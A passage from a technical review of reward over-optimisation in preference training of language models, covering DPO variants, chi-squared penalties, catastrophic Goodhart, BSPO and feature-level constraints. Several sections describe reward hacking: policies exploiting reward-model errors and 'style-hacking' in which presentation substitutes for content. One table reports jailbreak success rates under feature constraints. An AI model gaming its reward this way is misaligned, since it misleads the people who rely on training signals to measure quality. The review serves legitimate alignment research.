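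to a version of DPO that also uses length-normalised probabilities, and call the result N-DPO. If both answers start with a mean token probability of 0.5, moving them to 0.6 and 0.4 incurs no penalty. Moving them to 0.3 and 0.2 does.

Length normalisation makes the penalty stable, but the penalty then constrains the sum of two geometric means, which is not the total probability of the pair. Holding that sum steady does not stop probability from moving to other answers. If the answers in the opening example have 200 tokens each and start at a mean token probability of 0.5, log ratios of −8 and −13 lower the sum by only about 5%. At λ = 0.1, the largest value in the sweep, this drop adds about 0.0003 to the loss.

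The penalty has more effect on the outlier tokens described earlier, whose log ratios fall to around −10. The gradient of a token's log probability contains a factor of one over its probability, so rare tokens tend to dominate the penalty's updates. If the pair has lost probability overall, the penalty mainly raises the probability of the tokens that have become least likely. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the penalty moved the lowest log ratio in each answer closer to zero and left the other tokens much as they were under DPO. The chosen answers also kept roughly their original likelihood throughout training.

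The other two models fit this account less well. In OLMo-7B, the most extreme log ratio moved closer to zero, from −57 to −28, but in Mistral-7B it moved further away, from −23 to −40. In both models, the average token log ratio was further below zero under N-DPO than under DPO. The cause may be the learning rate, which was about three times higher for N-DPO because Im and colleagues tuned it separately for each method.

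The table gives the main results after one epoch of training on UltraFeedback. The win rates are length-controlled and come from AlpacaEval 2. The benchmark rows give the average change, in percentage points, on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| | DPO | DPO with supervised loss | N-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, win rate | 23.7% | 20.1% | 25.5% |
| Mistral-7B, benchmarks | −2.8 | +3.9 | −1.0 |
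| Llama-3.1-8B, win rate | 21.7% | 4.1% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, benchmarks | −3.3 | +0.5 | +3.0 |
| OLMo-7B, win rate | 9.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% |
| OLMo-7B, benchmarks | −1.6 | −4.9 | +0.7 |

N-DPO beat DPO on both measures for all three models. Llama's win rate rose by 15% in relative terms, though the abstract claims more than 20%. Much of the improvement may come from length normalisation, since setting λ to zero while keeping the normalisation lowered the win rate by only 0.7 to 1.9 points. Adding the penalty to SimPO, which has no reference model, slightly lowered the length-controlled win rate for two of the three models.

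The comparison with the supervised loss is less reliable. Llama's win rate of 4.1% is far below the 18.8% it had before any preference training, which suggests a badly tuned baseline. On the older AlpacaEval 1, the paper reports a score of 76% for this combination of model and method in one table and 94% in another. Im and colleagues also did not compare the methods across KL budgets, so it is unknown whether N-DPO delays the point at which quality starts to fall.

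Guo and colleagues address the missing information more directly. With u for the margin βh, the DPO loss splits into two parts:

−log σ(u) = −u/2 + log(2 cosh(u/2)).

The first part rewards raising the probability of the chosen answer and lowering that of the rejected one. The second is smallest at u = 0 and does not depend on which answer won, so it acts as a regulariser that needs no preference label. Training could therefore apply it to any two answers, but DPO applies it only to the labelled pairs. Guo and colleagues extend it to all answers by treating everything outside the dataset as one large answer, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled answers. Each labelled answer is so improbable that this large answer has a probability of almost exactly 1 under both models. In practice, the new term therefore mostly penalises moving each labelled answer's probability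 away from its reference value, which the original loss never does.

When a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained on Anthropic's dialogue data at β = 0.1 with DPO, its answers grew much longer and its win rate fell substantially. With the new method, PRO, both stayed close to their first measured values. Underdetermination cannot be the only cause of the growth in length, because KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad and should not be underdetermined, also went from 114 to 236 tokens per answer and lost 6.6% in win rate. With β tuned for each method, PRO's length-controlled win rate on a Mistral model was modestly higher than DPO's, at 20.2% against 18.4%.

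Another option is to weight the updates to the two answers separately. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) describes the updates of DPO and IPO as entangled, because the strength of each answer's update depends on the gap between the two scores. In a disentangled loss, it depends only on that answer's own score. The chosen answer therefore still receives upward updates when its score is low, even if the gap is already wide.

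### Missing information or a wrong reward?

Over-optimisation has similar symptoms in RLHF and DPO but different causes. In RLHF, training raises the probability of answers that the reward model scores too highly. In DPO, an answer outside the dataset never appears in the loss, so its probability depends on side effects of updates to other answers, even when the preference labels are perfectly accurate.

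Tang and colleagues' offline policies support the distinction. The policies learned directly from the gold model's labels, but their quality still rose and then fell, so errors in a learned proxy cannot explain the decline. A limited set of comparisons can explain it, though the experiment did not test whether probability had moved to unseen answers.

The two causes overlap. A separate reward model also learns only from differences between labelled answers, so the data don't determine its scores for unseen answers either. But in RLHF, the explicit KL penalty on the policy's own answers limits the effect of those scores. In DPO, the policy is also the implicit reward model, so anything the data leave undetermined in the reward is also undetermined in the policy.

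Rafailov and colleagues suggest that this could also explain why a small β is risky. In the token-value reading of DPO, the value of a partial answer is a soft maximum over the values of all possible next tokens, including tokens that never followed that text in the data. As β shrinks, the soft maximum approaches the single highest value, so one overestimated token can inflate the value of the partial answer. They did not test this explanation, and their toy experiment showed no clear effect of β.

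## Would a stricter penalty on output probabilities work better?

A stricter penalty can slow the decline in quality, and in some tests nearly stops it. The evidence that it also produces better answers than a well-tuned KL constraint is much weaker. A stricter penalty might help because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between policy and reference probabilities, so a policy can favour rare answers with little penalty. Researchers have tried divergences that grow faster, and a penalty on tokens that are improbable under the reward model's training data.

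### What the logarithm hides

Let z = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). If the reference model gives an answer once in a thousand samples, a policy that always gives that answer has z = 1,000 and a KL divergence of 6.9 nats. For an answer that the reference model gives once in a million samples, z is 1,000,000, but the divergence only doubles, to 13.8 nats. In 10,000 samples from the reference model, the first answer would appear about ten times and the second would almost certainly not appear, so the learned reward for the second answer would be a guess.

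The optimal policy under a KL penalty has the same weakness. It scales each answer's probability by exp(r/β), so with rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, one overestimated answer can become up to 22,000 times as likely. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) conclude that KL is too weak to prevent over-optimisation. They argue that existing methods make poor use of preference data and that a better penalty could get more from the same pairs.

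Their argument depends on coverage, which is how well the answers in the data represent the answers a policy would give. They measure it with a coefficient,

C(π) = E[z], averaged over the policy's own answers.

The reference model has C = 1, and the two policies above have C = 1,000 and C = 1,000,000. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* distinguishes global coverage, where the coefficient is bounded for every policy, from partial coverage, where it is bounded only for the best one. Global coverage is unrealistic for language models, so theorists look for methods with single-policy concentrability, which need the data to cover only the policy they are trying to match. DPO lacks this property, and a policy that the data barely cover can lead it to the wrong result.

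### From log z to z + log z

The chi-squared divergence penalises poor coverage directly:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ Σ π_ref(y | x) (z − 1)² = (C(π) − 1)/2.

Huang and colleagues could not simply substitute it for KL in DPO. DPO's derivation needs an optimal policy that gives every answer some probability, and a chi-squared penalty alone can reduce a probability to exactly zero. They therefore use both:

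maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · χ²(π ‖ π_ref) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Solving for the reward gives β(z + log z) plus a constant that cancels between two answers to the same prompt. Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO) therefore replaces log z in DPO with z + log z, which changes one line of code. It also clips the margin between the two answers so that extreme ratios cannot dominate.

| z | log z (DPO) | z + log z (χPO) |
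|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −3.0 | −2.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 23.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 1,006.9 |

The extra reward needed to justify a change in probability is β times the difference between two entries in the same column. Making an answer 20 times as likely takes a reward advantage of 3β under DPO and 22β under χPO. Large falls in probability require almost the same reward disadvantage under both. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy can make an answer at most about ten times as likely under χPO, compared with 22,000 times under DPO.

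The extra term also separates two cases that DPO treats as equal. In the earlier example, log ratios of +2 and −3 gave a DPO loss of 0.474 at β = 0.1, and so did −8 and −13. Under χPO the losses are 0.256 and 0.474, so training favours the first case, in which the chosen answer gains probability. Once both answers have become very unlikely, though, z is close to zero and χPO's loss is almost the same as DPO's, so χPO does little to raise their probabilities again.

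### Pessimism and its price

Huang and colleagues prove that, with n preference pairs and a suitable β, χPO's average true reward falls short of any comparison policy's by at most an amount proportional to

√(C(comparison policy) / n).

Four times as much data halves the possible shortfall, and a comparison policy with four times the coefficient needs four times as much data.

The proof relies on pessimism, which means judging an answer by the lowest quality it is likely to have. If the learned reward has a typical error of ε on the reference model's answers, its average error on another policy's answers can grow to about ε√C. The χPO policy maximises its own implicit reward minus a penalty that increases with C, so it moves towards poorly covered answers only when their estimated reward is high enough to outweigh the possible error. β must be large enough to stop the policy from exploiting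 errors in the reward, but not so large that the policy becomes too cautious.

A toy problem from the paper shows the effect. It has four possible answers, and the table uses the version in which two of them each have a 5% probability under the reference model. One of these rare answers is the best, with a reward of 1, and the other is worthless. A common answer has a reward of 0.5. About 12% of datasets with ten comparisons contain neither rare answer, and a reward model trained on such a dataset may confuse the two. Here are the optimal policies for that wrong reward at β = 0.2:

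| | Reference | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common answer (reward 0.5) | 50% | 44% | 70% |
| Best answer (reward 1) | 5% | 0.4% | 2% |
| Overrated answer (reward 0) | 5% | 53% | 15% |
| Remaining answer (reward 0) | 40% | 3% | 13% |
| Average true reward | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

DPO ends up worse than the reference model, while χPO improves on it despite learning from the same mistake. Part of the gap comes from comparing the methods at the same β; at β = 0.5, DPO's average would be 0.33. But Huang and colleagues construct a harder case in which DPO fails at every β, and adding a supervised loss on chosen answers does not provide the guarantee either.

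The guarantee has demanding assumptions. Preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model, the language model must be able to represent the optimal policy, and both answers in each pair must come from the reference model. The constant in the bound also grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve single-policy concentrability if preferences can be circular. The best β depends on the comparison policy's coverage, and they do not know how to choose β from data.

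Even when these assumptions hold, the bound is too loose to be useful with any realistic dataset once the policy has moved 10 nats or more from the reference model. C is always at least e^KL, which is about 22,000 at 10 nats and 485 million at 20 nats.

### Other divergences

KL and chi-squared are both f-divergences, which have the form Σ π_ref(y | x) f(z), where z = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). For KL, f(z) is z log z, and for chi-squared it is ½(z − 1)². Pipano and colleagues worked out which functions allow a DPO-style loss. In the usual case, the slope of f must fall to minus infinity as z approaches zero. Earlier work also required f to be convex, but they show that this is unnecessary.

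They also found another explanation for why chosen answers lose probability. A loss of this kind solves the original problem, but it also solves one in which the penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those inside it, the optimal policy for the second problem multiplies the probability of each dataset answer by at most the value of z that minimises f. That value is 0.37 for KL, 0.57 for χPO's mixture and 1 for their own proposal, SquaredPO, which uses f(z) = ½(log z)². SquaredPO therefore does not force dataset answers to become less likely, though the result does not prove that they keep their probability.

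SquaredPO replaces log z with (log z)/z in the loss. This is equivalent to dividing β by z, so an answer that falls to a tenth of its original probability has ten times the β. Under DPO, 99.6% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first epoch of training kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

### Do the stricter penalties improve answers?

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, using the Reddit summaries from earlier experiments and GPT-4o as the judge. Pipano and colleagues included χPO in the Llama 3 experiment described earlier. The table gives Pythia's win rates against a baseline and Llama 3's against its starting model.

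| | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, β = 0.05: DPO | 55.8% | 50.3% | 38.0% |
| Pythia, β = 0.05: χPO | 56.5% | 56.1% | 48.0% |
| Pythia, β = 0.005: DPO | 14.7% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| Pythia, β = 0.005: χPO | 50.6% | 52.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3, β = 0.01: DPO | 51.8% | 45.0% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3, β = 0.01: χPO | 51.2% | 48.9% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3, β = 0.01: SquaredPO | 50.8% | 50.6% | 51.0% |

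χPO is clearly more robust to long training and to a small β. It does not eliminate over-optimisation, since its win rate at β = 0.05 still fell by 8 points between the second and fourth epochs. Nor does it clearly reach a higher peak. After one epoch at β = 0.05, the difference from DPO was well within the margin of error, and DPO had already peaked about halfway through that epoch.

The same β also constrains the methods by different amounts. At equal β, χPO stayed much closer to the reference model in KL divergence, so some of its advantage could come from departing less from it. Neither experiment compared the methods' quality at equal KL, which would show whether the shape of the penalty itself matters.

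This objection applies even more to SquaredPO. Its win rate stayed almost constant but was barely above the 50% that an unchanged model would score. After one epoch, the three methods had nearly equal length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, between 29.2% and 29.6%. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings throughout, so SquaredPO might improve with tuning.

Reinforcement learning research provides some independent support for the chi-squared penalty. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward on a base policy's behaviour. They prove that the proxy reward minus a chi-squared penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. A stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty. When they trained policies for traffic control, pandemic response, blood glucose regulation and RLHF, chi-squared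 often achieved a higher true reward than KL and was less sensitive to its coefficient.

Their preferred penalty compares how often two policies reach each situation and take each action there, not just how likely they are to take each action once there. In a traffic simulation, a small change in driving can lead to very different traffic. For a language model, the two comparisons are equivalent if one treats the whole answer as a single action, as χPO does.

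### Rare answers with enormous rewards

A KL penalty fails in a more extreme way if a few answers have enormous errors in their reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. They prove that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. If the error causes the heavy tail and true utility is light-tailed, these policies are no more useful than the reference model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

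The trick is to produce extreme answers very rarely. Suppose the probability of a reward above x is 1/x³, which is heavy-tailed, or e^(−x), which is light-tailed. Each policy below gives just enough answers with a reward above some threshold to raise the average by at least 10:

| Threshold | Share of answers above it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
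| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

Raising the threshold reduces the KL divergence needed for the same gain when the reward has a heavy tail, but not when the tail is light. A chi-squared penalty would prevent the policy from exploiting this in the example, because C rises from about 100,000 to 10 million between the two heavy-tailed rows. If the reward's standard deviation under the reference model is finite, a policy can raise its average reward by at most √(C − 1) of those standard deviations.

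Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models for heavy-tailed scores, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random token sequences were heavy-tailed.

Sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored about 1.9 points above the average and was extremely improbable. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain about 0.02 in average reward. This is reasonable evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these two models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

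A KL penalty can fail even when errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that utility keeps growing as β shrinks if utility and error are both light-tailed, utility is unbounded and the error is independent of utility. They think real reward models violate independence. For example, a proxy might score very good and very bad answers exactly but make large random errors on mediocre ones. Its errors would average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores would go mostly to mediocre answers. Kwa and colleagues suggest that such dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even though reward models appear light-tailed.

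Even when the reward error is heavy-tailed, the bad policies are only one family among many with a high reward, and training may not find them. A bounded reward rules them out. But if developers cap KL at a fixed value, as some RLHF systems do, Kwa and colleagues expect almost no gain in utility when the error is heavy-tailed.

### Penalising only unfamiliar tokens

KL and chi-squared penalties restrict all movement away from the reference model, even towards answers that the reward model can judge well. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), which is meant to restrict only movement beyond the reward model's training data. BSPO gives the reward model a second output, which predicts the next token in that data. A token counts as supported if its predicted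 probability exceeds 0.0001.

During PPO training, a separate network estimates the value of each partial answer. When a token is unsupported, BSPO sets the training target for that value to a fixed minimum, lower than any actual value. Supported tokens keep their ordinary values. The policy learns to avoid text that leads to unsupported tokens, but BSPO adds no penalty for large changes in the probabilities of supported ones. For example, if a token has a 1% probability in both the data and the reference model, the policy can raise it to 90% without a penalty from BSPO, although the KL at that position would be 3.8 nats.

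The test for support does identify answers that the reward model ranks less accurately. Dai and colleagues collected answers from three PPO runs and measured how often a proxy reward model and a gold model ranked pairs of answers the same way. The two models agreed in 72 to 76% of cases when the answers contained only supported tokens, and in 58 to 62% when they contained unsupported ones. Unsupported tokens became much more common as PPO over-optimised.

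The main BSPO experiment used a 7-billion-parameter policy and proxy reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels and scored the results. BSPO's gold reward kept rising with all three proxies and ended higher than that of ordinary PPO, PPO with a KL penalty, two kinds of reward-model ensemble and a method that caps the proxy reward. PPO runs with different KL penalties over-optimised at smaller KL divergences than BSPO reached without any decline in gold reward. This is stronger evidence than χPO has, because it compares true quality with how far the policy moved. But BSPO's published algorithm also keeps a KL penalty, so the results may not come from the support rule alone.

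Dai and colleagues also compared methods using a reward model trained on real preference data, with GPT-4o as the judge. Between 79 and 158 training steps, BSPO's win rate against the starting model rose from 58% to 62%, while that of PPO without a KL penalty fell from 51% to 47% and that of the more cautious of the two ensembles fell from 53% to 52%. The test did not include PPO with a KL penalty, so it does not show whether BSPO keeps its advantage over KL outside the synthetic set-up.

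BSPO worked well with thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.000001, but improved more slowly when the threshold was ten times higher or lower than that range. The rule cannot correct errors on familiar text, where the proxy still disagreed with the gold model about a quarter of the time.

### Coverage of what?

χPO's penalty measures distance from the reference model, which indicates coverage only if that model wrote the answers in the dataset. Barla and colleagues point out that this is often false. The answers in UltraFeedback come from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outside researchers cannot compute. A small reference model may find a typical GPT-4 answer very improbable, so χPO would penalise it heavily even though the data cover it. The opposite error is also possible, where an answer is common under the reference model and missing from the data. Related work extends χPO to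 other flaws in the data but not to this one. *SquareχPO* (2025) deals with preference labels that are noisy or altered to protect privacy.

Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, does not require knowing where the data came from. It splits the preference pairs into subsets and trains a small add-on to the model on each, using a version of DPO. An answer's final probability depends on the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, after an adjustment that makes their implicit rewards comparable. If one model gives an answer a high probability because of a quirk in its subset, a low probability from another model can keep the final probability low. PEPO improved on DPO with models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. Its guarantee applies only to a simplified setting with finite lists of prompts and answers, and exact sampling takes longer when the models disagree. Agreement between the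 models also doesn't always mean that the data covers an answer well, because models that start from the same reference model can share its mistakes.

All these methods score answers by the probabilities of their tokens, which can be a poor guide to changes in meaning. Suppose a policy raises the probability of the word "not" at one position from 10% to 90%, reversing the meaning of a sentence. The ratio of new to old probability is 9. If the policy also adopts a harmless rewording in which each of 20 tokens becomes 1.5 times as likely, the ratio for those tokens together is about 3,300. The rewording then counts 3.7 times as much as the reversal on DPO's logarithmic scale, and about 300 times as much on χPO's scale.

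## Can the constraint be placed on interpretable features inside the model?

Feature-level constrained preference optimisation (FPO) places the constraint on features, which are directions in a model's internal activations that often match recognisable concepts, by penalising changes in them. In its developers' tests, FPO performed about as well as DPO and TDPO and needed less memory than TDPO. The developers did not test whether it reduces over-optimisation, and later research casts doubt on how well such features capture what a model computes.

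### Distance in tokens and distance in meaning

*Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* argues that divergences between token probabilities are a coarse proxy for differences in behaviour, which is a reason to look inside the model. It gives the example of "Hi there", which is one letter away from "Hit there" but much closer in meaning to "Good morning to you", with which it shares no words.

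The example overstates the problem, because KL divergence compares distributions, not strings. If the reference model writes "Hit there" once in a million answers, a policy that writes it half the time has a KL divergence of at least 6.2 nats. If the reference model uses the two real greetings equally often, a policy that always says "Good morning to you" has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats.

A more careful objection follows from the chain rule. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026), a paper on agents that act by writing text, splits the KL divergence between two policies into a part for the meaning they choose and a part for the wording within each meaning. The usual penalty charges both at the same rate, as in this invented example:

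| | Reference | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hi there" | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| "Good morning to you" | 30% | 60% | 22% |
| "Go away" | 10% | 10% | 34% |
| KL from meaning | | 0 | 0.21 |
| KL from wording | | 0.21 | 0 |

Policy A has only changed its usual greeting, while policy B is now rude three times as often, yet their total KL is the same. But if the reward depends only on meaning, the best policy keeps the reference model's wording and uses its whole KL budget on meaning. Changes in wording use up the budget only when the reward responds to wording, as learned rewards do when they favour length or formatting. A penalty on wording may then be useful because it limits these changes in length or formatting.

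Na, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, apply the objection to single tokens. If the reference model favours "cat" and gives "kitten" and "table" the same low probability, KL penalises a shift to either word equally. Their penalty is based on the Wasserstein distance, the smallest weighted amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The weight is larger when the two tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent them in the model, are further apart.

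With PPO and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the Wasserstein penalty beat a KL penalty in 61% of comparisons on Reddit summaries and 62% on Anthropic's dialogue data. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it won 53% of the summary comparisons, which is too close to 50% to mean much with a few hundred comparisons. The two penalties also had a correlation of 0.92 during training on summaries, so they mostly registered the same changes in the policy. Because the Wasserstein penalty works one position at a time, it cannot account for paraphrases that change the sentence structure.

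### What a sparse autoencoder does

At each layer, a language model represents each token in its context as a vector of activations, which has 2,304 numbers in Gemma-2-2B. Each number rarely stands for a single concept. Many researchers believe that models store more concepts than they have dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at a time.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover these directions. It turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of feature activations c, then rebuilds h from them:

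c = ReLU(W_enc h + b), ĥ = W_dec c,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on the total size of c, which pushes most features to zero. Yin and colleagues, who developed FPO, used SAEs with about 16,000 features, of which fewer than 50 were strongly active at once. To find out what a feature represents, researchers look at the texts that activate it most, or have a language model describe them.

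### FPO step by step

FPO keeps the structure of TDPO₂ but replaces its token-level KL with a difference between features. For each preference pair, it works as follows:

1. The policy and the reference model both process the chosen and the rejected answer, and an SAE converts their activations at one layer into features.
2. FPO averages each feature's activation over the tokens of the answer. (The printed formula has a sum, but the text describes an average.)
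3. It takes the k strongest features in each model, combines the two sets into one set I, and computes the squared error D(y) = (1/k) Σ_{i∈I} (c̄_i − c̄_ref,i)², where c̄ is the averaged activation.
4. It combines the errors for the two answers into a penalty, δ = α[βD(y_l) − sg(βD(y_w))], where sg again marks a value that training treats as constant.

The loss is −log σ(u), with

u = β[log π(y_w | x)/|y_w| − log π(y_l | x)/|y_l|] − γ_ref − δ.

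Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, and γ_ref is β times the same length-normalised difference under the reference model. With α = 0, this is DPO with log ratios averaged over tokens rather than summed. As in TDPO₂, the penalty's only direct effect is to hold the policy close to the reference model on rejected answers.

Because FPO normalises by length, the same β gives a smaller implicit reward than in DPO. In the earlier example of a 100-token answer whose tokens each gain 0.05 nats, the implicit reward at β = 0.1 is 0.5 in DPO and 0.005 in FPO. FPO's margins therefore tend to stay close to zero, so the loss hardly reduces the weight of pairs that the policy already ranks correctly.

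As with DPO, developers can compute the reference model's contribution once and store it. It consists of one number per pair, γ_ref, and k feature values per answer. With k = 50, the features for 60,000 pairs would take up about 24 megabytes, compared with about 63 terabytes for TDPO₂'s next-token distributions. Yin and colleagues do not explain what happens when a feature is strong in the policy but missing from the reference model's stored top k.

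They present the penalty as a cheap substitute for KL and support this with a proof. If the SAE reconstructs the final layer's activations accurately and the logits have changed only slightly, then

KL(π_ref ‖ π) ≤ (M²/2) ‖c − c_ref‖²

at each position, where M limits how strongly the features can affect the logits. But FPO averages over positions before it compares the models, and the proof does not cover that step. If a feature rises by 1 on half the tokens and falls by 1 on the other half, D is zero even though the next-token distributions may have changed a great deal. A jump of 50 at one token in 100 also counts the same as a rise of 0.5 at every token, so FPO has a blind spot much like that of DPO's sum over tokens.

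FPO also does little to address the argument about meaning. It gives both models the same text and compares their activations, so it never measures how close "Hi there" is to "Good morning to you". Its best results came from the last of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, where activations determine the next-token probabilities almost directly. When Yin and colleagues compared the feature penalty with KL on 32 sets of answers, the two gave similar results for how tightly each method constrained the policy. This supports using FPO as an efficient approximation of KL, but it doesn't show that FPO measures anything KL misses.

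### How well FPO performed

Yin and colleagues fine-tuned two Gemma models on conversations, then trained them for one epoch on UltraFeedback with each method. GPT-4 Turbo compared FPO's answers directly with those of the other models on AlpacaEval 2. In the table, a figure above 50% favours FPO. SimPO uses no reference model.

| FPO against | 2B, length-controlled | 2B, raw | 9B, length-controlled | 9B, raw |
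|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 54.7% | 55.1% | 51.2% | 52.4% |
| DPO | 51.7% | 50.8% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| TDPO₁ | 51.5% | 54.4% | 50.8% | 50.2% |
| TDPO₂ | 50.9% | 54.0% | 50.2% | 49.9% |
| SimPO | 51.1% | 52.2% | 50.2% | 51.8% |

With 805 questions, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. FPO never leads another preference-trained model by more than that on length-controlled win rate, and on the 9-billion-parameter model FPO is level with TDPO₂. The abstract reports a gain of more than 5 points over state-of-the-art baselines, but in these results FPO gains that much only over the fine-tuned model before any preference training.

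The DPO baseline may also be too weak. It used β = 0.1, while Liu and colleagues found that other models did best at 0.01 or 0.02. SimPO with an added KL penalty, which is simpler than FPO, scored 50.6% on the length-controlled measure against 50.2% for FPO.

On the 2-billion-parameter model, FPO ranked 64.1% of preference pairs correctly, against 59.9% for DPO and 64.2% for TDPO₂. The entropy of its answers was 1.68, the same as for TDPO₂ and barely above DPO's 1.66. Ranking accuracy is a poor guide to answer quality, so these figures mainly confirm that FPO behaves like TDPO₂.

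FPO's clearest benefit is that it used about 17% less GPU memory than TDPO₂, and about as much as SimPO. When Yin and colleagues constrained the first and middle layers as well as the last, ranking accuracy fell to 51.4%, close to chance. They conclude that constraining a single layer makes training more stable, but the extra layers may just have made the total constraint too strong.

The FPO paper does not compare methods across KL budgets or test directly for reward hacking. Its experiments use one epoch and one value of β, so they cannot show whether FPO delays the point at which quality starts to fall.

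### Choosing which features to constrain

An SAE lets developers constrain some features and leave others free, which a penalty on the whole next-token distribution cannot do. Yin and colleagues tried this on Gemma-2-2B. For each behaviour, they found the 50 features most active on relevant text and checked them on larger datasets. They then trained the model with and without the constraint on those features.

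| Features constrained | Measure | Constraint off | Constraint on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-related | Successful attacks | 30% | 80% |
| Harmful | Successful attacks | 30% | 5% |
| French | Output in French | 80% | 3% |
| JSON formatting | Correct JSON when asked | 46% | 4% |
| Positive sentiment | Positive output | 65% | 5% |

An attack here is a prompt designed to make the model comply with a harmful request. In the first row, the constraint probably kept the safety features at their values in the reference model, so the policy could not learn to refuse. A regulariser that constrains the wrong features can therefore block the change that training is meant to produce.

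That explanation fits some rows less well than others. Constraining the positive features made 95% of the output negative, and constraining the negative features made 93% of it positive. A constraint that only preserved the reference model's behaviour should not push the output to opposite extremes. These results look more like suppression of the chosen features, but the published table omits the reference model's scores, which would help distinguish suppression from preservation.

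Either way, developers have to know what each feature does before they constrain it, and its activity alone is weak evidence of that. A feature that is active on harmful requests might help the model comply, or it might help the model recognise the danger and refuse. The constraint should limit the first kind of feature and allow the second to become more active.

The right features to edit may also vary between prompts. *DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) edited SAE features while a model was writing, without changing its weights. Editing the same features for every prompt lowered Gemma-2-2B's win rate on the original AlpacaEval from 17.5% to 9.3%. Choosing the features based on the prompt gave a win rate of 19.3%.

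### Which features preference training moves

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, investigated what the preference objective rewards. They froze two instruction-tuned Gemma models and trained a small adapter on UltraFeedback with SimPO's loss. The adapter worked by strengthening or weakening SAE features at one layer, so every change it made was to a feature with a description.

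A language model used the features' descriptions to sort them into "alignment" features, which concerned ideas such as ethics, safety and honesty, and "style" features, which concerned formatting, lists and punctuation. To see which group mattered, Ferrao and colleagues switched off the adapter's changes to one group at a time and measured the preference loss.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
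| Change in share of active features: alignment | −44% | −54% |
| Change in share of active features: style | +155% | +256% |
| Loss with all changes | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Loss without changes to alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Loss without changes to style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |

The adapter lowered the loss mostly by changing style. Ferrao and colleagues call this "style-hacking", a form of reward hacking in which presentation substitutes for content. The evidence is causal for the adapter but not for ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every layer. The sorting of features also agreed only moderately well with human labels.

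The experiment produced an extreme case of over-optimisation. On the 9-billion-parameter model, the adapter reached a lower preference loss than a fully fine-tuned SimPO model (2.46 against 2.74). But its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 34.7% before training to 0.2%, and its score on school mathematics problems from 76% to zero. SimPO has no KL penalty, and the researchers suspect that the adapter pushed style features to extreme values until the text became incoherent.

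Ferrao and colleagues then trained new adapters that could not change style features. The larger model's win rate rose to 5.6%, and both models scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. They see this as a promising alternative to a general KL penalty. But 5.6% is still far below the untrained model's 34.7%, so the adapter still had other ways to lower the loss at the expense of quality.

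Wedgwood and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different method. In two Gemma models and a Qwen model, the features that distinguished chosen from rejected answers mainly concerned the text's style and organisation. Both studies used versions of UltraFeedback rated by models rather than people. Wedgwood and colleagues used GPT-4's ratings, and Ferrao and colleagues used a reward model's. The results may therefore reflect what those models rated highly as much as they reflect preference training in general.

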